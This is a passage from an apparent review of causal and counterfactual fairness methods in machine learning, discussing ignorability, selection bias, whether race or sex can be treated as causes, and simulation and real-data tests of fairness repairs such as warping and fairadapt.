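Ignorability is a natural assumption in a randomised trial because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. The untreated patients would on average have looked like the treated ones if they had received it. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that almost all the counterfactual fairness methods they found make the same assumption about sex or race, often implicitly.

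It follows from two common modelling assumptions. One is that the noise terms are independent of each other. The other is that the protected attribute has no causes among the recorded variables and shares no hidden cause with them. A person's features then depend only on their group and on noise terms that have the same distribution in every group. Setting everyone's group to a must therefore produce the same distribution of features in both groups:

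P(X(a) | A = b) = P(X(a) | A = a) = P(X | A = a)

Here X(a) stands for the features a person would have as a member of group a.

Fawkes and colleagues accept this assumption for sex at birth in a whole population, since birth sex is close to random. They don't accept it for race, which is already correlated at birth with parents' education, income and neighbourhood. Jung and colleagues argue that it also fails for photographs, where "sex" means a set of visible characteristics that other attributes can influence.

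But few datasets cover a whole population. Kusner and colleagues illustrated counterfactual fairness with American law students' college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. In these data, ignorability means that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the test, with the same results as the women who actually applied. But in the 1950s, most such men would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female.

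Fawkes and colleagues' second example involves a disability that halves the time a person can study each day. Anyone who gets good enough grades to apply despite this is probably exceptional, but the standard model treats them as an average applicant. Suppose 1,000 people have the disability and 1,000 don't, and 200 in each group are exceptionally talented. In the group without the disability, all 200 apply, along with 400 others. Only 100 disabled people apply, all of them exceptionally talented. Yet ignorability implies that, without their disability, the disabled applicants would look like the other applicants, only a third of whom are exceptionally talented.

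Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the general population. They then prove that a model with independent noise and an attribute without causes can reproduce the true counterfactuals in the dataset if and only if ignorability also holds among the people with S = 1. This is equivalent to a condition on selection:

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

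for all groups a and a′ and all features x that occur in group a. If 2% of women and 4% of men apply to law school, for example, being male would have to double every woman's chance of applying, whatever her grades.

The condition holds if the data cover everyone or come from a random sample. Otherwise, the effects of group and features on selection would have to balance exactly, and there is rarely a reason to expect that.

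The condition can sometimes be shown to fail. Women make up 33% of the American census data that many fairness papers use, but 50.9% of the population, so they are selected at 47.5% of the rate of men. The data include everyone in the census database who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours, so Fawkes and colleagues take a woman who meets the rules to have a 100% chance of selection. For the condition to hold, her chance of selection as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible.

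Therefore, no model of the usual kind can give the correct counterfactuals for these data, although the test doesn't show how large the errors are. Passing the test would prove little, because the test detects only extreme violations. A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model still satisfies demographic parity in the dataset, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it has no further causal meaning. Nabi and Shpitser estimated path-specific effects from the same census data, so the conditions that would guarantee identification aren't met for their estimates either.

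Fawkes and colleagues consider two ways to keep a causal interpretation. One is to compare only people who would have entered the dataset whatever their sex, but nobody can tell who those people are. The other is to imagine that an applicant's sex changes at the moment of application. Grades and test scores came earlier, so they would stay the same, and a method that adjusts them would not be estimating the effect of that change.

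### Claiming less

Bothmann and colleagues want to identify the joint distribution after an intervention on the mediators and the outcome, with everyone's sex left unchanged. They write that individual causal effects "can never be identified" and call their warping method "quasi-individual".

This avoids the problem of unknown ranks but still requires data on all confounders and a correct causal graph. They describe this assumption as possibly optimistic and untestable. Selection can cause the same kind of error as an unrecorded confounder. Suppose a bank has lent only to people with high savings or a steady job. Every low saver in its records then has a steady job, so the records make low savings look less risky than they are.

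The intervention also replaces each woman's outcome with one from the men's distribution. No lender or government can set a borrower's repayment this way. In this step, the FiND world defines a fair outcome and does not predict the result of any policy.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) avoid individual pairings by drawing new noise for the counterfactual. Their example is a student whose homework depends on ability, sex and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. The counterfactual student has the same ability and a different sex, and may have a different neighbour. Counterfactual fairness then requires boys and girls of equal ability to have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity at each level of ability.

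The most accurate predictor that meets this condition ranks each student's original prediction among those for students of the same sex and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank over both sexes. The ranks are used only to preserve accuracy, so the method doesn't assume that the student would have kept their rank. Generali Lince and colleagues also give an upper limit on the unfairness that remains when they estimate the predictor from a sample. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many students.

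These guarantees require that ability is independent of sex and that a known formula recovers ability from a student's features and sex. The first requirement is a version of "we're all equal", and selection can violate it, as it does among the applicants with a disability. The second is just as demanding, because someone has to decide how to compare girls' and boys' grades. If girls average 70 in homework and boys 80, the grades alone don't determine whether a girl with 70 is as able as a boy with 80 or as a boy with 70.

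### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the data fit several causal models, an analyst can report the whole range of answers those models give. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this for path-specific and counterfactual effects. In the loan example, there are four types of people: those who would have high savings in either group, in neither, only in group A, or only in group B. The records limit how common each type can be, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest effects possible within those limits. These bounds are the tightest possible for a given graph.

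The range of 43% to 86% for group B's low savers is a bound of this kind, but it assumes ignorability. If a hidden factor may affect both group and savings, we can infer nothing from group A's records about what group B's members would have saved as members of group A, so the range becomes 0% to 100%.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data. The table shows some of their results. An effect of 0.1 means the probability of a positive prediction rises by 10 percentage points.

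| Simulated case | True effect | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder, one kind of person | 0.151 | −0.455 | 0.545 |
| Independent noise, one kind of person | 0.344 | 0.088 | 0.505 |
| Independent noise, whole population | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.184 |

In the first row, the analyst knows that the person's actual probability of a positive prediction is 45.5%, but the bounds on the counterfactual probability are 0% and 100%. The bounds become narrow only when the noise terms are independent, an assumption that selection tends to break.

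Wu and colleagues also applied their method to eight groups in the census data, counting effects of up to 0.1 in either direction as fair. The bounds showed discrimination in four groups and fairness in one, but were too wide to decide the other three. The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, so a missing or reversed arrow could make the bounds wrong.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much an answer would change if an assumption failed by a given amount. Suppose the lender replaces group B's savings and repayment rates with group A's, which gives an overall repayment rate of 82%. This assumes that 60% of group B's borrowers would have had high savings as members of group A. If the share were 70% because of selection, the overall repayment rate would be 84%, and each further 10 percentage points would add another 2 percentage points.

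*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies this approach to fairness metrics. It notes that group membership almost always affects who ends up in a dataset, so there is nearly always some selection bias. In its experiments, causal fairness metrics changed in proportion to the amount of selection. But the paper assumed that counterfactual fairness was identified, so its experiments varied the selection and not the pairing of individuals. The analyst also has to decide how much selection is plausible, which usually requires information about people missing from the data.

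### The decision a person deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to recover something other than a life in another group. They assume that behind each recorded decision, such as approving or refusing a loan, there is a "desert decision", the one the person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities. The recorded decision is a measurement of it that discrimination may have distorted. They make three main assumptions:

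- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, what a person deserves doesn't depend on their group.
- Errors go in only one direction within each group. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an undeserved approval, and nobody in the advantaged group gets an undeserved refusal.
- There is an auxiliary variable that helps to predict what people deserve but doesn't affect how often decision-makers treat them unfairly.

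Suppose an auditor rates loan applications as strong or weak, and the loan officers never see the ratings. Group B is the disadvantaged group, and all applicants are otherwise alike on paper.

| | Strong applications | Weak applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 84% | 52% |
| Approved in group B | 60% | 30% |
| Deserved approval, in either group | 80% | 40% |

The last row follows from the other two. In group B, the officers approve only deserving applicants and wrongly refuse the same share of deserving applicants for both ratings. They approve 60% of strong applications and 30% of weak ones, so strong applications must deserve approval twice as often. In group A, the officers refuse only undeserving applicants and wrongly approve the same share of undeserving applicants for both ratings. They refuse 48% of weak applications and 16% of strong ones, so undeserving applications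 must be three times as common among the weak. Both conditions hold only if 80% of strong applications and 40% of weak ones deserve approval. The officers therefore refuse a quarter of the deserving applicants in group B and approve a fifth of the undeserving ones in group A.

In general, if μ is the approval rate for a given group and rating, the share of people with rating z who deserve approval is

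τ(z) = μ(B, z) × [μ(A, strong) − μ(A, weak)] / {μ(B, strong) × [1 − μ(A, weak)] − μ(B, weak) × [1 − μ(A, strong)]}

With these figures, the formula multiplies group B's approval rates by 4/3.

An analyst can partly check the assumptions against the data. If they hold, group A must have an approval rate at least as high as group B's for each rating, and strong applications must be approved more often than weak ones in both groups, or less often in both. But data that pass these checks can still come from a process that violates the assumptions. For example, if the officers also approved 5% of the undeserving applicants in group B, the formula would estimate that 44% of weak applications deserved approval, not 40%. Zhang and colleagues provide corrections for violations of each assumption, but the analyst has to supply the size of the violation. In simulations where 10% of the decisions assumed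 to be error-free were wrong, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of unfairness only 84% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which researchers sent employers 4,870 invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The auxiliary variable was résumé quality, which the researchers had assigned and employers did not see as a label. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all decisions differed from what the applicant deserved, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85% to 2.36%.

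This figure is half the gap in callbacks, as it must be under their assumptions, because the researchers randomly assigned each kind of name to half of the résumés. The method adds an estimate of who was treated unfairly. Most of the unfairness was discrimination against applicants with Black-sounding names. The estimated chance that employers would turn down a deserving applicant with such a name was close to zero for many résumés and higher for others. It was about 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200 résumés, almost all of them for sales representative jobs.

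This case is unusually favourable because the names are random, and a lender would struggle to find an auxiliary variable as good as an assigned résumé quality. The first assumption also doesn't define what anyone deserves, since deciding by coin toss would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues let a decision-maker give the disadvantaged group extra support, but the decision-maker has to choose how much.

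The method also takes the recorded characteristics as given. It corrects how a lender treated people with the same savings but leaves each group's distribution of savings unchanged. If group B has low savings because of earlier discrimination, its members deserve fewer loans under this definition. The method applies to decisions like approvals, which a lender can get wrong, but not to outcomes like repayment, which many of the equalised distributions change.

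## Can race or sex be treated as a cause at all?

Ignorability involves comparing the people in group B with what they would have been like as members of group A. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that this comparison makes sense for race or sex, and if they are right, better data would not solve the problem.

### No causation without manipulation

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle assign. Savings can be a cause of repayment under this rule, because a lender could give grants to randomly chosen borrowers. An experimenter could not assign race in this way, and a borrower born into another race would arguably be a different person.

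Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, concludes that race is not a causal variable but can help us understand the effects of variables that are. In the loan example, if nothing confounds savings and repayment, Holland could say that savings have a larger effect in group B than in group A, but not that belonging to group B has an effect. Causal decomposition in health research can satisfy this restriction because it changes a factor such as savings without changing anyone's race. Counterfactual fairness is incompatible with it because it depends on what would happen if a person's group were changed.

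Judea Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if practical limits prevent experiments on it. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) borrow a comparison with smoking from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with otherwise similar non-smokers. The parallel is imperfect because Holland's criterion requires only that an experiment be imaginable. An experiment on smoking is easy to imagine, but it is hard to say what an experimenter would change in an experiment on race.

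### Effects that are part of the category

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) notes that most objections to treating race as a cause have been about whether it can be manipulated. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the stronger objection that many supposed effects of sex or race are part of what these categories are, so even a perfect imaginary experiment could not separate the effects from the categories.

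Their target is modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in a causal model can change while all the others stay the same. In the Berkeley admissions example, the model has two equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To calculate the direct effect of sex in the maths department, an analyst sets everyone's department to maths and compares the admission rates with sex set to "male" and "female". Setting the department replaces the first equation and keeps the second. The answer is correct only if g would still describe admissions when everyone applied to maths.

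Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to introduce the problem. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Under modularity, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its effects on anything else. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all of them stopped, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion. Attending Mass is therefore a constituent of the category, not an effect of it. Causes come before their effects, as when a thrown rock breaks a window, whereas constituents make a thing what it is at a given moment, as hydrogen and oxygen make up water.

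They think sex works in the same way. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard maths as a subject for men. If as many women as men applied to maths departments, the social meaning of both maths and sex would change, and admissions officers might treat women differently. The function g would then have changed although the analyst meant to change only f. The argument runs as follows:

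1. A causal graph can predict the result of changing one mechanism only if the other mechanisms stay the same.
2. Sex and race, in the sense that matters for discrimination, consist partly of social patterns, such as who studies which subject.
3. Changing one of these patterns changes the category, and may change how people treat its members.
4. So a graph with arrows from sex or race to these patterns can't predict what would happen if someone removed one of the arrows.

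The second premise is the most controversial. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't try to defend it fully, but they support it with a thought experiment. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind, but this isn't discrimination in the sense that worries us about sex, because earlobes have no social meaning. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, attached earlobes would be more than a physical trait, and rejecting people for having them would become discrimination.

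The example makes a good case that social patterns explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. It is less convincing about what sex is, because one could accept everything in it and still regard the patterns as facts about how society treats women. Philosophers also disagree about whether social facts are part of what race is. Mossé and colleagues contrast "thin" views, which define a person's race by appearance and ancestry alone, with "thick" views, which add social facts. One thick view includes the employment, insurance and housing conditions statistically associated with appearance and ancestry. A lender who holds such a view might have to count low savings as part of what it is to belong to group B.

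The third premise is more plausible for large changes than for small ones. Adding one woman to a maths department does not change what people expect of women, but equalising a distribution changes a whole group at once. DiNardo and colleagues gave a similar but milder warning about general equilibrium effects, since a union would still be a union however many workers joined.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also criticise VanderWeele and Robinson's proposed comparison, in which the black population has the same socioeconomic distribution as the white population. They doubt that it helps to decide whether a practice discriminates in the present world, where the distributions differ. This objection is reasonable if the question is about discrimination. But a health researcher can still use the comparison to estimate how far a programme would narrow a gap, as long as the programme leaves the other relevant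 mechanisms roughly as they are.

### What would have to change?

Anyone who rejects the constitutive argument still has to say what a change of race involves. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that a university would have admitted an applicant called Nora if she had not been Latina. Before testing such a claim, they argue, a modeller should specify

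- what race is, whom the modeller consulted about this, and why they chose this view,
- whether a causal model or a comparison of possible worlds will decide if the claim is true, and whether the two would agree,
- which facts about Nora stay the same, and why it is socially meaningful to keep them,
- what is lost by turning race into a single variable,
- and whether the chosen view of race could itself do harm.

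Kasirzadeh and Smart describe three views of race. A biological view defines races by ancestry and physical features, sceptics deny that races exist, and constructivists hold that history and political power created them. They think perhaps only the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated, lets a modeller change someone's race without changing anything else about the person.

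Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same, which is not quite right. Kusner and colleagues fix only the noise terms and let features such as test scores change. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how we know which facts do not depend on race, and this question applies to any causal model.

Comparing possible worlds doesn't avoid the difficulty. In this approach, the claim about Nora is true if the university admits her in the worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. In one world, she has the same grades but different parents and a different school. In another, she has the same school but better grades, because her teachers expected more of her. The university might admit her in only one of these worlds, so somebody has to decide which is more similar to ours.

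### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the effect of perceived race or sex instead of the actual trait. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name that an employer reads. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait.

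This timing also helps avoid post-treatment bias, the error of adjusting for something that the treatment has already affected. If race is treated as a cause that begins at birth, almost everything in a person's records comes after it. But if the treatment begins when a loan officer reads the applicant's name, the applicant's savings come before it, so the analyst can adjust for them without causing this bias.

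For the same reason, the proposal offers little support for equalising savings. The loan officer's perception can't have affected money the applicant had already saved, so it has no indirect effect through savings to remove. Earlier perceptions, such as those of teachers and employers, may well have affected savings, but each would be a separate treatment with its own starting point.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, object that people often can't perceive race separately from other relevant features. After reading a name associated with black Americans, an employer may also view the applicant's university, home town and work experience differently. Mossé and colleagues agree that the proposal only moves the modularity problem from race to its perception. Name-swapping experiments can still test how employers respond to a name,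 but the objection casts doubt on the further claim that the employer saw two candidates who differed only in race.

### A bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which can change separately. They recommend two research designs. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a name. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. To study neighbourhood as an element, for example, a researcher might compare black families who moved to different neighbourhoods for reasons unrelated to their circumstances.

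The second design resembles comparing high and low savers within group B, which assigns nobody to another group. But it doesn't give the effect of race as a whole, because its elements may interact and nobody has a complete list of them.

The political scientist Tom Pepinsky endorses the approach, but in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014) he suggests that such studies manipulate the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, not race itself or its elements. Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one element of the bundle could rearrange the rest. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that sends out so many résumés from applicants called Jamal that employers in the city change their minds about how common the name is among black people. A few thousand résumés spread across many employers are unlikely to have this effect, but a national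 policy that changed a whole group's savings might.

### Describing race at two levels

Mossé and colleagues try to keep the thick view of race and still treat race as a cause. They use causal abstraction, a theory of how a simple causal model can summarise a more detailed one. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. A detailed model describes how the bird responds to crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, and a simpler one describes how it responds to red and blue. An alignment assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simple model is a valid abstraction if it is causally consistent with the detailed one, meaning that changing a shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour.

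Redness can make the bird peck even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Colour and shade just don't belong in the same causal model. Mossé and colleagues treat race like colour, and its constituents, such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, like shades. Race and its constituents therefore belong in separate models, and modularity has to hold within each model but not between them.

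On this account, an experiment with names can measure an effect of race if

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

where the two résumés differ only in the name. The equation holds exactly only if every way of changing race has the same effect. Suppose a lender approves 5 percentage points fewer applications when the name suggests group B, and 15 points fewer when the address does. The effect of race then has no single value until somebody decides how to combine the two. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, but they leave open whether any definition of race achieves even that across different settings. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal agnosticism about race*, is more doubtful, arguing that race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause. Tolbert recommends withholding judgement.

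Abstraction also leaves moral choices open. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a man had lost his job because he was attracted to men. The US Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept the job, and concluded that the employer had discriminated on the basis of sex. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost it. Mossé and colleagues can state precisely how the two comparisons differ, but the theory doesn't determine which one the law should use.

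The theory also helps fairness methods less than it helps experiments. An experiment on names needs only the effect of race on a later decision. A graph for warping has an arrow from group to savings, with savings as a mediator. This graph may be right, but then the thick view of race is wrong about savings. If savings are instead a constituent of the group, the arrow is like one from red to crimson, a pair that abstraction is meant to keep out of the same model, and the lender has no indirect effect through savings to remove.

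### Leaving race as it is

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use backtracking counterfactuals instead of interventions. They keep every equation of the causal model and consider what different starting conditions would explain a different outcome. Since no mechanism changes, they don't have to assume that one could change without the others.

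In a hiring example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group and to anyone else whose qualification score is above zero. Scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. Bynum and colleagues keep a rejected minority applicant's group fixed and look for scores that would lead to an offer, whereas an ordinary counterfactual would change the applicant's group to the majority. In the simplest version, they draw new scores from the population and keep those that would lead to an offer. The kept scores average 0 for the majority, because every score is kept, and about 0.8 for the minority, because only positive scores are.

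They call the features that a person could change the opportunity set, S. A model gives groups g and g′ equal opportunity if, for every outcome y,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, g′)

where the asterisks mark values under the alternative starting conditions. The employer fails this test because the minority needs higher scores for the same offer.

In a simulation with older and younger applicants, one of the qualifications depended on circumstances related to age. No model passed an individual-level version of the test, not even one that made random predictions, because the groups differed in that qualification. When Bynum and colleagues included LSAT scores in the opportunity set for the law school data, none of their four models passed either, including one that satisfied counterfactual fairness. They conclude that the remedy in such cases is to change the process that produced the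 imbalance. A modeller who considers the imbalance acceptable can leave the qualification out of the set, and a model can then pass. This is much the same moral choice as deciding which variables are admissible.

Backtracking might show that Nora needed better grades than other applicants to get in, but not whether the university would have admitted her if she had not been Latina. It also provides no equalised distribution to train on. It doesn't require anyone to cut an arrow, but the law school graph still has arrows from race to grades and LSAT scores. Anyone who regards patterns in grades and scores as part of race could still object that the graph is wrong.

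### Do rank-preserving interventions escape?

Bothmann and colleagues' rule changes only the mediators and the outcome. They consider this a philosophical advantage and cite Kohler-Hausmann's critique as a reason not to intervene on sex or race.

This answers the objection that nobody can assign a person's sex, but not the constitutive argument, which is about the arrows that leave sex in the graph. The real-world graph still has arrows from sex to the loan amount, savings and the outcome. The modeller has to know their effects to remove them, and there would be no effects to remove if sex were not a cause. The method also relies on modularity, because it assumes that the men's distributions would stay the same in a world where sex made no difference.

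Using the men's version of each equation for a woman has the same mathematical effect as changing her sex in the equations, which is what fairadapt does, whatever value the sex column holds afterwards. The constitutive argument therefore applies to both methods.

One could describe the calculation without calling sex a cause. The modeller sorts the records by sex, estimates how savings are distributed among men of each age, and assigns that distribution to women of the same age. This requires no arrows from sex, but without them the modeller can't use the graph to justify changing savings and not age, and has to argue on other grounds, for instance that women should not be disadvantaged by having less money. The arrow from savings to outcome can remain, because an experimenter could change a person's savings.

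### A standard instead of a finding

One can read the FiND world, which is "normatively desired" by name, purely as a statement of what a society wants. On this reading, the lender decides to treat borrowers in group B as if they had group A's savings and repayment rates, without claiming that group B would repay at 82% under some intervention. That decision can be unwise or expensive, but it can't be false in the way a forecast can.

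Some of the critics' own ideas fit this reading. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the purpose of anti-discrimination efforts is to change the social meaning of categories, and they want models that show how a category's meaning depends on its parts. Mossé and colleagues define "norm discrimination" as worse treatment that a person would not have received if race itself had been constituted differently. If savings are part of what it means to belong to group B, equalising savings changes what belonging to it means. This change is a problem if the equalised world is meant as a forecast, but it may be the aim if that world is meant as an ideal.

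Someone still has to specify an ideal, and the men's distributions are only one candidate. If some men can save more because their wives do most of the unpaid work at home, men would probably save different amounts in a world where sex made no difference. Bothmann and colleagues call for transparency about the normative assumptions behind any use of their method.

This reading weakens one of the uses they propose for the warped data, finding the people who suffer most from discrimination. They compare each person's prediction in the real and warped data and treat the difference as a measure of discrimination. In the German credit data, this comparison led them to conclude that young women faced the strongest discrimination. If the warped data only express a standard, the difference measures how far a person's real prediction is from that standard, not how much discrimination has harmed them.

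Some differences are hard to interpret as discrimination in any sense. The predicted probability of being a good risk fell from 91% to 87% for a 57-year-old man and from 93% to 89% for a 66-year-old man, though warping had changed nothing in either man's record. Their predictions fell because the new model was trained on data in which warping had changed the women's savings, loan amounts and outcomes. Bothmann and colleagues take the drops to mean that both men benefit from discrimination in the real world, but the same model gave young men higher predictions than before.

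## How well do these constructions work in experiments?

Even if a FiND world is only an ideal, researchers can simulate its distributions and check whether an algorithm reproduces them. Bothmann and colleagues generated records for the same invented borrowers twice, once with the effects of sex and once without. They tested how closely warping and fairadapt could turn the first set into the second.

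### Simulations with a known fair world

The simulation ran 1,000 times, each time with 10,000 borrowers for training and 1,000 for testing. It used the causal graph for the German credit data. In one version, both methods received the correct graph. In the other, sex also affected age, but both methods used a graph without an arrow from sex to age.

| | Warping, right graph | Fairadapt, right graph | Warping, missing arrow | Fairadapt, missing arrow |
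|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average prediction before | 11.2 points | 11.2 points | 17.2 points | 17.2 points |
| Gap after | −0.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Gap after, middle 95% of runs | −1.5 to 1.2 | −2.7 to 2.9 | 2.0 to 5.1 | 2.4 to 8.8 |
| Rank correlation with the FiND world | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With the right graph, warping and fairadapt both close the gap on average, but fairadapt's results vary about twice as much from run to run as warping's. Bothmann and colleagues also tested whether each variable had the distribution it should have in the FiND world. Warping failed this test in at most 0.4% of runs, while fairadapt failed it in 9% of runs for loan amounts, 28% for savings and 18% for risk.

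This comparison favours warping because Bothmann and colleagues fitted it with the same kinds of regression that had generated the data, whereas fairadapt's forests, with default settings, had to learn the relationships without that advantage. Warping would lose the advantage on a lender's data, which don't come from a known formula.

With the arrow missing, warping leaves about a fifth of the gap and fairadapt about a third. The rank correlations rise slightly, so a method can put individuals in nearly the right order and still give one group predictions that are too low. The missing arrow would be easy to spot, because the records would show that men and women differ in age. The simulation didn't include an unrecorded common cause of savings and repayment, which would leave no such sign in the records.

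The usual fairness metrics do not reliably show whether warping has worked. Bothmann and colleagues checked five of them and counted a metric as satisfied if the ratio between the groups was within about 5% of 1.

| Warped data | Metrics satisfied, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Right graph, men as reference | 4.7 |
| Missing arrow, men as reference | 4.0 |
| Right graph, women as reference | 2.5 |

A modeller who relied on these metrics would prefer a wrong graph to a correct one that used a different reference group. When the arrow was missing, men and women even received positive predictions at the same rate, although their average predicted probabilities still differed by 3.6 points. These figures support Bothmann and colleagues' refusal to judge warping by such metrics.

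### German borrowers and Wisconsin mortgages

For real data, there is no FiND world to compare the results with. Bothmann and colleagues trained models on 800 of the 1,000 German borrowers and tested them on the other 200. Accuracy for women was 71% on the recorded data, 75% on the warped data and 69% on fairadapt's data. The test set probably contained about 60 women, so a difference of four percentage points is two or three people. Each model also predicted a different version of the women's outcomes.

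Warping and fairadapt both raised women's predictions, left men's unchanged on average and altered savings more than loan amounts. But the four women whose predictions rose most under warping, aged 20 to 22, were all different from the four under fairadapt, aged 24, 26, 27 and 37. This casts doubt on using either method to identify the people who face the strongest discrimination.

Leininger and colleagues used a much larger data set of 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of applications from white applicants and 48.6% of those from Black applicants, who made up only 5.2% of the total. The first four rows of the next table show one minus the difference between the groups, so 1 means no difference. The last row shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen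 refused one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| | Recorded data | Fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| False-positive rates | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| False-negative rates | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

The differences between the groups nearly vanished, and the AUC barely changed. The 25 simulation runs gave a similar result. The largest difference fell from about 22 points to at most 3.6, while the AUC was 0.887 on the recorded data, 0.886 with fairadapt and 0.893 with warping.

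The stable AUC on the mortgage data is weak evidence that fairness doesn't make predictions worse. Both methods leave white applicants' records unchanged, and only about one in ten of the pairs that the AUC compares includes a Black applicant. Even a very bad repair of Black applicants' records could therefore have changed the AUC only slightly. The outcome variable is also the lender's decision, not repayment, so the data can't show whether the newly "approved" applicants would have repaid their loans.

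### A test that coin tosses can pass

Leininger and colleagues say their approach resolves the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. To support this, they trained eleven further models on recorded data, with an increasing penalty for any difference between the groups' average predictions. The AUC fell as the penalty rose when they measured it against recorded outcomes, which is the familiar trade-off. The AUC rose with the penalty when they used outcomes from fairadapt or warping instead, as it did in the simulated FiND world. They conclude that both methods approximate the FiND world and that no causal effect of group remains.

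The transformed outcomes have no gap between the groups, so a model whose predictions have no gap has an advantage in predicting them. This would be true however the gap was closed, as the loan example shows. Suppose a model predicts the recorded repayment rate for each combination of savings and group. A second model subtracts 7.25 percentage points from each of the first model's predictions for group A and adds 7.25 to each one for group B, so that both groups average 74.75%. The lender then replaces group B's outcomes with tosses of a weighted coin that comes up "repaid" 82% of the time, whatever the borrower's savings.

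| AUC measured on | First model | Model with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.686 | 0.637 |
| Coin tosses for group B | 0.565 | 0.598 |

Equalising the predictions lowers the AUC on the recorded outcomes and raises it on the coin tosses. By the experiment's logic, the coin tosses approximate the FiND world, although they contain no information about anyone in group B. Leininger and colleagues look mainly at whether the AUC rises and advise against reading much into its level, although the low value might make a modeller suspicious.

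The experiment can still detect when a repair has failed to close the gap in outcomes, but closing the gap doesn't prove that group membership no longer has an effect. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in the college that discriminated against men in one department and women in the other.

Other methods have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues define their ideal distributions so that fairness and accuracy can't conflict on them. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) fits its models to transformed training data and scores them on transformed validation data. These scores show how well a model predicts the transformed data, but not whether the transformation was right.

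Scoring every model on the recorded outcomes is also a flawed test if those outcomes are biased. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) points out that a correct decision may then lower a model's measured accuracy. For example, if a biased lender refused a good applicant, a model that approves the applicant is marked wrong. Part of the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy then comes from past unfairness in the recorded outcomes.

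### Adding the bias on purpose

To measure how well a repair works, researchers need outcomes that neither the bias nor the repair has changed. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) started with outcomes they treated as correct and added the bias themselves. They did this with synthetic data and with criminal records from Broward County, then trained models on the biased outcomes and tested them against both the biased and the original ones.

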